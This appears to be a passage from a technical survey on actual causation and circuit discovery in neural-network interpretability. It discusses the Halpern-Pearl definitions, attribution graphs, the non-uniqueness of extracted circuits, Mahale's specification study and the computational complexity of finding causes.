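Lewis's 1973 theory counts any chain of but-for steps as causation. This rule handles the two assassins, but it also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. According to Beckers and Vennekens, almost everyone else rejects the rule. Halpern and Pearl's definitions do not make causation transitive either, and with the two equations above, the boulder is not a cause of survival no matter which variables we freeze.

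However, the result changes if we add a variable for the boulder's arrival at the hiker's head. If we remove the boulder's fall but hold its arrival fixed, the hiker sees nothing coming, doesn't duck and dies, so the fall now satisfies AC2. In a network, variables for individual edges play the same role as the arrival. An analyst who corrupts a component while freezing one of its outgoing edges can therefore find an "actual cause" whose removal alone would not have changed the output.

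### When dependence passes along a chain

Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives two conditions that together make but-for causation transitive. Suppose A is a but-for cause of B, and B is a but-for cause of C. Then A is a but-for cause of C if every path from A to C goes through B, and if each possible value of B can be produced by some value of A. The boulder example fails the first condition, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as through the ducking. The dog bite example fails the second, because the bomber presses the button whether or not the dog bites.

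Halpern also gives a necessary and sufficient condition. Some alternative value of A must lead to a value of B such that C changes when A and B both have their new values. Billiards is the typical case. If the player doesn't shoot, the first ball stays still, so the second does too. Checking this condition takes about as much work as changing A and observing C, so the condition explains why a chain holds but saves little experimental work.

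Mueller expects such conditions to fail in most networks. Many neurons feed B at once, so A alone can rarely set B to a particular value. A can also affect C through paths that avoid B. If B is one neuron in a layer between A and C, every other neuron in that layer offers such a path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The exception would be a bottleneck that all of A's influence must pass through. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is one, but it is hard to interpret, and Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among neurons, heads or features.

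This argument shows that dependence may fail, not that it usually does. Halpern's two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and parallel paths need not cancel. But a bottleneck doesn't guarantee dependence by itself. The button press is a bottleneck between the bite and the explosion, yet the explosion doesn't depend on the bite. Similarly, a neuron can change the residual stream without changing the answer.

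*Skill Path* (2024) proposes testing the whole path from A through B to C as well as its two links, and treats success on all three tests as confirming that A affects C. The boulder example would pass, because if we remove only the boulder's influence on the ducking, the hiker stays upright and dies. The path is therefore real, but the hiker's survival still doesn't depend on the boulder. To find out whether C depends on A, we have to change A and let everything else respond.

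### A succession feature with no inputs

Circuit searches often keep a component only if changing it measurably affects the output, which can remove the early part of a chain. Mueller re-examined a circuit that Marks and colleagues published in 2024 for Pythia-70M, a very small model. The circuit covered text with numbered lists, where the model predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. It combined a mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in the text with one that promotes the next item in a series. The second mechanism appeared as a "succession" feature in the attention output of layer 3, with no incoming edges, so the circuit showed that the model used succession but not how it recognised a series.

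Mueller reran the same method, changing only the target from the difference between two tokens' logits to the activation of the succession feature. The new circuit contained features and edges missing from the original. One chain went from features for particular numbers in the earliest layer to features for sequences of numbers in any order, and then to features for increasing sequences. Another went from features for commas in general to features for commas in lists of numbers. The succession feature turned out to respond mainly to numerical series.

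This example shows that a component with no inputs in a circuit may have many in the network. It doesn't show that the early features had no effect on "4", since a nonzero effect can be too small to pass a search's threshold. The example also covers only one feature in one small model, and Mueller labelled the circuit's features by hand.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) also traces circuits to an internal target, the strength of the model's activation along a chosen direction. It calls them "reconstruction" circuits because they depend on the chosen endpoints and may not show how the activation forms naturally from the input.

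Keeping every local dependency would make a circuit unreadable. Even Mueller's circuit for one feature included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the examples more than succession. How much to keep depends on the purpose. Editing or pruning a model may require only the components that affect the output, but predicting its behaviour on new inputs also requires knowing how it builds the intermediate steps. To explain a single prompt, an analyst could first find the components that affect the output, then find what affects each important one. Mueller advises treating each edge in the result as a claim about only the two components it connects.

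### Multiplying influence along paths

Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem because each edge into a feature measures a contribution to that feature rather than to the output. A path traced back from the output can still end before it reaches the prompt, because error nodes have no inputs. In one representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest started at error nodes.

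A path's strength is the product of the scaled edge weights along it, and a distant node's total influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all the paths between them. If A supplies 40 percent of B's input and B supplies 50 percent of the output's, the path through B has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the only other path from A to the output has a strength of 0.03, A's total influence is 0.23.

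Because the method drops the signs first, cancelling paths add up. Suppose A is the only input to both B and C, and B adds 2 to the output while C subtracts 2. Each supplies half of the output's input in absolute terms, so A's influence is

1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1,

the highest possible value, although removing A would leave the output unchanged. This is the boulder again.

Keeping the signs would fix this example, but not the errors that thresholds cause. Suppose a feature switches off when its input falls below 1. If its input is 1.1 and A supplies 0.2 of that, removing A switches the feature off. If its input is 5 and A supplies 0.9, removing A lowers it to 4.1 and the feature stays on. A supplies about 18 percent of the input in both cases, so its influence on the feature is the same.

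Measured effects agree with influence fairly well, but not closely enough to replace an experiment. The rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier compares only their order, so their sizes may still differ. Ameisen and colleagues also found that influence predicted an ablation's effect on the output better than direct edges alone did, which suggests that the longer paths are informative. When they compared the local replacement model with the original, the normalized squared error was already about 0.4 after one layer. Over more layers, the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions.

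A path in the graph may also be shorter than the model's own. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a seven-step path all through Copenhagen features. Using a cross-layer transcoder collapsed those steps into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features really do reinforce each other from layer to layer in the model, the graph hides that process.

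High influence is also a poor guide to controlling an answer. In Birardi and Paulo's experiment with state capitals, swapping the most influential features redirected only 4.2 percent of answers, while swapping groups of features chosen by meaning, with the same total influence, redirected 72.8 percent. The most influential features may still have been causes. If many of them support any capital city, the answer could depend on them even though swapping them would not select a different capital.

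### Answers of many tokens

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. An attribution graph for the fiftieth token of a reply treats the first forty-nine as given, just like the prompt. If the graph leads back to a word the model wrote earlier, another graph is needed to explain why the model wrote that word. When a model has written out its reasoning, the graph for the final answer may show little more than the model copying the answer from the line above.

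Summing the prompt's direct influence on each written token leaves out the influence of written tokens on one another, so it does not solve this. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a graph whose nodes are tokens instead of features. They add up influence along paths as Ameisen and colleagues do, and the weights into each written token sum to 1.

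For example, suppose a prompt word has a weight of 0.1 on the answer directly and 0.9 on a reasoning token, which has a weight of 0.8 on the answer. The word's total influence is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82,

while direct influence alone would give 0.1. The method improved the faithfulness of several ways of scoring prompt words, by up to 40 percent on average. But it sets negative influences to zero and assumes that influence combines linearly, so it cannot detect cancelling routes.

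Dependence can also fail to carry through a chain of written tokens. Suppose a model answers a polite request for a recipe with a reply that begins "Certainly", but would have begun with "Sure" if the request had been blunt. It would give the recipe after either word, but would refuse if the reply began with "Sorry". The recipe depends on the first word and the first word depends on the politeness, but the recipe doesn't depend on the politeness. To find this out, the analyst has to change the prompt and let the model write a new reply. Keeping the original reply tests only the prompt's direct effect on a later token.

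The analyst also has to decide which token to explain. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected reasoning tokens and combines the results into graphs for whole sentences. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* sometimes sums its internal target over all the response's tokens. Such totals can hide opposing effects. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, note this problem for image generators, where each graph explains one feature at one position and one step of the process, not a whole image.

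The analyst can also look for the point at which the outcome became likely. To do this, the analyst cuts the reply off after each token, has the model continue many times from there, and counts how often the continuation has the relevant property, such as containing a recipe. If the share jumps from 20 to 90 percent after one token, that token is a better target than the last word of the recipe. If the share rises gradually, no single token is a good target.

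### Sampled tokens

If the model samples its tokens, chance helps determine what it writes. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) points out that most work on actual causation leaves out this kind of chance. Urbaniak and colleagues add that when a causal model includes chance, the same context can lead to different events.

Suppose a model writes "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, and ablating a head changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The model wrote "yes". To decide whether it would have done so without the head, we could treat the sampler's random number as part of the context and reuse it. Suppose that number was 0.65. If the sampler assigns the lowest numbers to "yes", it writes "yes" below 0.7 before the ablation and below 0.6 after it, so the ablation changes the answer to "no". If the sampler assigns the lowest numbers to "no" instead,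 it writes "no" below 0.3 before the ablation and below 0.4 after it, so 0.65 gives "yes" both times. The result depends on the order in which the sampler lists the tokens, which has nothing to do with the head.

In Beckers's nondeterministic models, an equation can allow several values, so we can leave out the random number used to sample tokens. An effect depends on a cause if the effect might have been different without the cause. A chance outcome keeps its actual value if its inputs are unchanged. So if we ablate a head only while the model is choosing the tenth token, the first nine tokens stay the same, but the tenth and later ones may differ.

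This approach also gives a less strange account of Suzy and Billy. Beckers replaces the link between Billy's perfect throw and the bottle with chance, rather than making the throw miss. If Suzy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle may or may not shatter. Her throw is a cause because without it the bottle might have survived.

For language models, though, "might have been different" is too easy to satisfy. Unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, every token in the vocabulary has some probability. Any change that reaches the final scores then makes a different token possible, so almost every component counts as a cause. A useful version would have to account for the probabilities. Beckers (2024) began this extension in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* but considered it far from finished.

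Until then, it is easier to explain a token's probability than why the model sampled it. In the example, the head raised the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7, regardless of which random number the sampler drew.

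## Would two analysts find the same circuit?

Two analysts who extract circuits with different edges for the same output may both be right, because an output can have several causes. In the three-component example, {a, b} and {a, c} are both actual causes, and each analyst may have found one. Yavuz's disjoint sets of neurons are also a fact about the model, because anyone who repeats the exhaustive test with the same neurons and replacement values should find the same sets.

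The analysts may also have asked different questions, by choosing different corrupted prompts or alternative tokens.

Disagreement is worrying when two analysts ask the same question but find different circuits because of an arbitrary setting, such as a random seed or the order in which a program tests the edges. The disagreement then comes from the analysis rather than the model, and neither circuit is good evidence of what caused the output.

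*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why explanations vary. Estimation error is variation between random seeds, datasets and settings, and standard statistical practice can deal with it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, so repeating the same measurement more carefully doesn't help.

### A network with two equally good circuits

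The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B.

To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network's output perfectly, so they are equally faithful. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out only {A, B}. Any other measure of simplicity would also score {A} and {B} equally, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

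An analyst can distinguish between two circuits by changing one component of the network and comparing the network's response with the response each circuit predicts. A circuit predicts that changing a component outside it will have no effect.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
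| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the full network in every column. An analyst who wants to explain only the case X = 1 can also arrive at {A, B} by removing components. If we remove A, the network still outputs 1, but the circuit {A} predicts 0. Removing B rules out {B} in the same way. {A, B} is also the actual cause of Y = 1 under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, for the same reason that the lightning and the match together caused the fire.

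If some circuit fits perfectly, adding interventions can only reduce the number of circuits that fit. But it is hard to know which ones to add. In this example, we knew where the two routes were. A large network may have redundant routes on only some inputs, and finding interventions that separate them is an open problem.

### Counting every circuit in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When they ran each circuit on its own, without the network's other neurons and connections, 85 circuits gave the correct output for every input. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average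 of 535.8 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with its activations.

They did not require the circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be others from the same set with extra connections added. But preferring simpler circuits did not leave a single explanation in their experiments.

Larger networks had far more explanations, where an explanation is a circuit plus one interpretation of its neurons. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. These are underestimates, because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Large models also use the same components for many tasks, which might limit the number of alternative explanations. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from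 ones had 3,209 working circuits in just its last few layers.

These circuits had to be right on all inputs. At least as many circuits will qualify as explanations of a single output, because they have to match only that output.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having many explanations may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network, since any explanation that works will do. It matters more for assigning responsibility, because two different circuits that are each enough to produce an output can't both be its only cause.

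### Circuits with little overlap in GPT-2 small

Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used an optimizer to choose edges of GPT-2 small that solve the IOI task when all other edges are set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both preferred the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

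The two circuits don't seem to be independent ways of doing the task. When the researchers removed either circuit and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, roughly what guessing between two names would give. If the circuits were independent, the other one should have kept working. Either both need some of the 96 edges they share, or edges outside both circuits interfere with the one that remains. The optimizer also favoured circuits whose removal hurts performance on the task, so the drop in accuracy partly reflects how the circuits were selected.

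The circuits from 20 such searches had 929 edges on average. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, though 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. The 11 edges alone gave the right name more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers then reduced them to three, which still gave the right name 86.7 percent of the time. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

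This tiny circuit illustrates why sufficiency is weak evidence about causes. The head is one of the IOI circuit's negative name movers, so it lowers the score of any name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no input to direct its attention, so it probably attends to all the words equally. It would then lower the score of the repeated name more than the score of the name that occurs once, leaving the right name with the higher score. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that the full model doesn't use.

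Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. With all three edges banned, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, though it still found good ones for each order of the names separately.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, many circuits with little overlap must exist. If edges' contributions are roughly additive, a large model has so many possible sets of edges that different sets will often reach nearly the same total. A small difference in the total doesn't change an answer the model prefers by a clear margin. The proof explains why alternatives are easy to find, but it suggests that some of them match the model by numerical coincidence and are not separate mechanisms.

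Some of their other results clearly concern arbitrary settings. ACDC normally goes through a layer's heads in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When the researchers shuffled this order, the circuits had 353 edges on average, of which only 174 appeared in every circuit. For Edge Pruning, they compared runs from different random starting points. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6 percent when the circuits only had to get the name right, but 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. As in the network with A and B, fewer circuits passed the stricter test.

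### Different edges, similar performance

Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by changing the words in a task while keeping the task the same. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, each for words in one frequency range or a mix of ranges.

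In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency ranges overlapped by 37 percent on average. Circuits from repeated runs on the same range overlapped by about 38 percent, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on fresh examples, not from word frequency.

Edges found for only one range of word frequency also helped with the other ranges. Adding them to a core of edges that all the conditions shared raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. If an edge found only for rare words did something special for rare words, it should have helped mainly with those. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

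To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a token at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or use a table it had memorized. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21 percent, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The results show that the search is noisy and that several circuits perform equally well. They don't show that the outputs were overdetermined, meaning that the model had several independent routes to the answer. Establishing that would require removing more than one circuit at a time.

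A circuit found for one variant of a task also does not always work on another. In only 43 of the 136 pairs of task variants in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* did each variant's circuit work on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. For example, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the eighth. These differences, like the clustering of IOI circuits by name order, seem to reflect how the model handles different prompts.

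The same researchers found that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. Each task's circuit fails on the other task, but a single circuit extracted from the mixture was about as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. Even a task circuit that is faithful on a given prompt may therefore contain edges that play no part in the answer.

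### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the result changes when analysts make different but defensible choices. The study concerns GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations:

- the objective used to search for a circuit
- how to ablate components
- which corrupted prompts to use
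- the metric for evaluating the circuit
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the prompt format
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

A specification is one combination of these choices. Mahale fixed the analysis in advance and planned 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 gave a result, and just over half of them used the same metric, because most circuits failed under the other three.

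The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent, but differences in circuit size limit how high the overlap can be. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can share at most 0.1 percent of their combined edges. Such pairs make up 18 percent of the total. The mean overlap was 14 percent, about 45 times what chance would give for two circuits of the median size, 200 edges.

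Mahale was mainly interested in what a company might tell a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's "general logic". Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns each circuit into a short statement of this kind. The statement gives the part of the network where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements:

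flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1),

where N is the number of specifications with a result, n is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements.

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Pairs of the same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Pairs of the same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
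| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The most common statement, from 41.1 percent of the specifications, was that the behaviour is distributed and located in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5 percent, was that it is sparse and located in late layers. A regulator who received both statements could not tell which was right.

Some of the seven choices, such as the corrupted prompts, change the causal question as well as the method, but this explains little of the variation. Comparing only specifications with the same kind of corrupted prompt lowered the flip rate by 2.2 percentage points, and comparing only those with the same kind of ablation lowered it by 3.0. Holding the metric fixed produced the largest drop, 13.8 points. Some metrics measure what a circuit does alone and others measure what happens without it, and earlier sections showed that these tests can favour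 different components.

Circuit size had a larger effect than any single choice. For circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for random circuits, so the circuits contain information about the model. The difference comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. A random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP layer, so it always leads to the same statement.

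For the same reason, the average flip rate of 27.1 percent understates the problem for circuits small enough for people to read. The circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same statement, which lowers the average. For circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, the flip rate ranged from 34 to 58 percent when the statement still included circuit size.

### A criterion for filing an explanation

Mahale proposes that a company should be allowed to file a statement only if enough of the defensible specifications agree on it. The criterion is

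share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. With α at 20 percent, the most common statement needs a share of 80 percent, and the IOI statement reached only 41.1 percent. Even a much simpler statement, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9 percent. The company would also have to list the specifications it considers defensible and publish the program that turns circuits into statements.

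This criterion spares the regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But it only measures agreement, and different specifications can lead to the same false or empty statement. The statement about circuits of 10,000 edges would pass easily, but the same statement about random circuits would pass too. A company could also pass by making its statements vaguer or listing fewer specifications.

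The criterion can also reject compatible explanations. Mahale's program records a circuit's location and size, but not what it does. Two circuits might both find the repeated name and copy the other name, yet lead to different statements because one includes more early edges. The flip rate therefore doesn't measure how often analysts would disagree about the algorithm.

### Do the circuits get the same examples right?

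Disagreement about the circuits' location would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable, so Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same sentences. They agreed on 60 percent of sentences, but two circuits with unrelated errors would agree about as often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95 percent of the time.

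This seems to conflict with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples in all but the smallest model. But its 75 copying circuits came from one search method with a fixed threshold for each model, and most kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy, while Mahale varied nearly everything and included ten-edge circuits, which may do little better than guessing.

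The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because both are compatible with circuits that perform about equally well overall but make different mistakes. The copying circuits in these larger models were right on 88 to 96 percent of examples, depending on the model. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79 to 92 percent, which is almost exactly the reported range. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples.

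Average accuracy may be good enough for an account of how a model usually performs a task, but not for explaining one output, because two circuits with the same average accuracy may differ on that output.

### What this means for a single prompt

All of these results on language models concern task circuits, and Mahale's cover only one task in one small model. A replication on Pythia-160M is planned. The flip rate may differ for single-prompt circuits or for larger models.

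There is still reason to expect a similar problem. An analyst who explains a single prompt doesn't have to choose a prompt format or a sample of prompts, but those two choices mattered least in Mahale's study, where fixing either one lowered the flip rate by less than one percentage point. The analyst still has to make the other five choices, and scores from one prompt are noisier than averages over many.

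Best-of-N sampling uses this variation by keeping the most faithful of several circuits for a prompt. But someone who sees only that circuit can't tell how much the others differed from it. Wu and Barez write that only "the true underlying circuit" can reproduce the model's full behaviour on its own, which assumes there is just one.

When the evidence can't distinguish between several circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes noise but can also remove causes. If each search in the network with A and B returns one of the two at random, the majority rule will always keep one and drop the other after three runs, although both are part of the cause.

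Keeping every edge that appears in any run would preserve both, along with a lot of noise. The analyst would then have to test the doubtful edges in the full network on the same prompt, by corrupting them individually and in groups.

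## Can actual causes be computed in a network?

Doubtful edges are easy to test individually and in groups when there are only a few, but the number of groups grows very quickly as edges are added. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the work grows even faster because an analyst may have to test each group under every possible contingency.

### The size of the search

In any one test, each variable has one of three roles. It can belong to the suspected cause and take its alternative value, belong to the contingency and keep its actual value, or be left to respond to the change. If each of n variables has only one alternative value, there are slightly fewer than 3ⁿ ways to assign the roles, because at least one variable has to belong to the suspected cause. The table assumes a computer that runs a thousand forward passes per second.

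| Number of variables | Role assignments | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 531,441 | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 40 days |
| 28 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 725 years |
| 144, one for each head in GPT-2 small | 5 × 10⁶⁸ | Far longer than the age of the universe |

For the 386,713 edges of Llama-3.2-1B, the number of assignments has more than 184,000 digits.

Yavuz needed only 4,096 tests for each group of 12 neurons because the neurons outside the tested subset were always free to respond. Allowing some of them to be frozen raises the number to at most 531,441. Fewer tests may be enough, because freezing one neuron while changing another makes no difference if both are in the same layer at the same token, where they can't affect each other.

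### Known complexity results

A clever algorithm might avoid most of these tests, but there are limits to what it can do in general. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one takes a long time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves any of them quickly in every case.

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete under the modified definition. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a causal model. Suppose a main switch controls several other switches, which copy its position, and a lamp lights if the main switch is on and the positions of the others satisfy some formula. All the switches and the lamp are off. The problem is to decide whether the main switch being off is a cause of the lamp being off.

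If we turn the main switch on, the others turn on too, except those we freeze at "off". Choosing a contingency therefore means choosing a position for each of the other switches. If the formula is "exactly one of switches 1 and 2 is on", turning the main switch on while switch 2 is frozen lights the lamp, so the main switch is a cause. For a long formula, finding the right switches to freeze is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

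The earlier versions of the definition are harder to apply. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) shows this for the 2005 version. Both earlier versions have a safeguard that must hold for many combinations of other variables, so even checking a proposed contingency can take a long search. Problems with this extra layer of search belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ.

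| Version of the definition | One suspected variable | A suspected set of variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if all variables are binary, otherwise Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Does not arise, because every cause is a single variable |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| 2015 (modified) | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

The D classes combine two questions: whether a suitable contingency exists (AC2) and whether no smaller set would do (AC3). *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* lists the modified definition as D₂ᵖ-complete, but that result is for the 2005 version.

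Finding circuits is also computationally hard, even in multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied three problems for a single input: finding a small circuit that is sufficient for the output, a small set of components that changes the output when ablated, and a small set that changes it when patched. All three problems are NP-complete, and even approximate solutions are hard to find.

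They also found easier problems. One is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. One method is to put the components in any order and search for a point where the first k components are faithful but the first k − 1 are not. Halving the range at each step takes about 19 tests for Llama's 386,713 edges. The resulting circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary components. Another easier problem is to check whether an output stays the same when a small group of neurons, chosen in advance, is changed.

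These results all concern the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to search than a model built to encode a logic puzzle, but an algorithm benefits only if it exploits the structure that makes the network easier to search.

### Ruling out many contingencies at once

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* presents CausEx_BaB (BaB is short for "branch and bound"), an algorithm that finds every actual cause of a network's prediction among binary input features. The algorithm must be given a causal model of how those features affect one another.

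The paper's example is a network that scores loan applicants for risk. One applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network's score is 0.66, and the bank classifies anyone at 0.5 or above as high risk. CausEx_BaB looks for the causes of this classification as follows:

1. It picks a candidate set, starting with single features, and switches them to their alternative values. It skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which enforces AC3.
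2. It marks every other feature as undecided, meaning that the feature may be frozen or free to respond.
3. It calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's score, whichever way the undecided features are settled.
4. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, no contingency can change the classification, and it discards them all together. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate satisfies AC2.
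5. If the range includes values on both sides, it picks one undecided feature and splits the problem in two, with the feature frozen in one half and free in the other. It then repeats steps 3 to 5 for each half.

The ranges come from interval arithmetic. If a neuron computes 2a − b, and a and b are each between 0 and 1, the result must be between −1 and 2. This range always contains the true result but can be too wide. If b always equals a, the result is a, which is between 0 and 1. Splitting narrows the ranges by removing some of this uncertainty.

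For the applicant's high income, the first range is 0.08 to 1.00, which is inconclusive because it includes scores on both sides of 0.5. After two rounds of splitting, there are four ranges, all above 0.5. High income is therefore not a cause by itself, and the algorithm has ruled out all 16 contingencies without testing each one. High expenses are a but-for cause, since changing them lowers the score to 0.41.

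Negative cash flow is a cause only under a contingency. In the equations for this applicant, removing it alone would create unsecured exposure, and the score would stay above the threshold. If we remove it and hold unsecured exposure at "none", the score falls below 0.5. Unsecured exposure acts much like a backup head that takes over after an ablation.

### What CausEx_BaB can handle

The researchers tested the algorithm on randomly generated causal models, using networks with 480 hidden neurons and a limit of 180 seconds per run. It finished every run with up to 28 features, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at 28. At 30 features a third of the runs timed out, and at 34 all of them did. Trying every combination worked for up to 20 features and always timed out at 22 or more.

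Network size mattered much less. With 10 features, increasing the number of hidden neurons from 96 to 8,160 hardly changed the running time. Limiting the search to causes of at most eight features let it handle more features in total, and one run in nine finished even with 56 features. But in the unrestricted runs, about 41 percent of the causes had more than eight features, so this limit can miss many causes.

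Of the 115 unrestricted runs that finished, 68.7 percent had more than one minimal cause, and 29.6 percent had at least 15. Exactly one cause was found in 13.0 percent. The remaining 18.3 percent had none, because no allowed change moved the output by more than 0.3. The models were artificial, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere, but they show that an analyst who stops at the first cause can miss many others.

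The researchers also tried a real application. They trained a network to flag households whose benefits might have been decided wrongly under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people in the United States buy food. Its input had 20 yes-or-no features, ten of which followed from the other ten under the program's rules. For example, a household "has an elderly or disabled member" if it has an elderly member or a disabled one.

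The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. CausEx_BaB found all the causes for each, usually in under five seconds, with a median of 23 minimal causes per profile. Treating the 20 features as independent raised the median to 50. Of the causes found this way, 14.9 percent were spurious, because the network would still have flagged the household once the dependent features were updated.

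These are causes of the network's flag, not of a caseworker's mistake. The network was right 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.3 percent for always giving the more common answer. Some causes also include features that nobody can change directly, such as being eligible.

More importantly for circuits, all the causes are input features. The hidden neurons are not variables in the causal model, so the algorithm doesn't show which of them caused the flag. In a language model, the closest equivalent would be finding which words in the prompt caused the answer.

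In principle, a similar search could cover attention heads, since each head can be corrupted, frozen or left to respond. But a responding head can take any value in a continuous range, while CausEx_BaB relies on yes-or-no variables and simple logical equations. The algorithm would need useful ranges for everything the transformer computes between one head and the next, and the paper leaves continuous causal models to future work. Even with those ranges, 144 heads are far more than the 28 variables the algorithm can reliably handle.

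### Sampling contingencies

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, testing a suspected cause means searching for any contingency that reveals that the outcome depends on it. Urbaniak and colleagues avoid the full search by replacing this test with probabilistic causal impact (PCI), a method that measures how much the outcome depends on the suspected cause on average across randomly drawn contingencies.

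Each draw selects some variables to change, alternative values for them, and other variables to freeze. The method then checks whether the outcome occurs with the actual values and whether it changes with the alternative ones. Averaging over many draws gives a graded score. The analyst chooses how likely each kind of draw is and can give less weight to far-fetched contingencies, much as Halpern's normality ranking excludes them.

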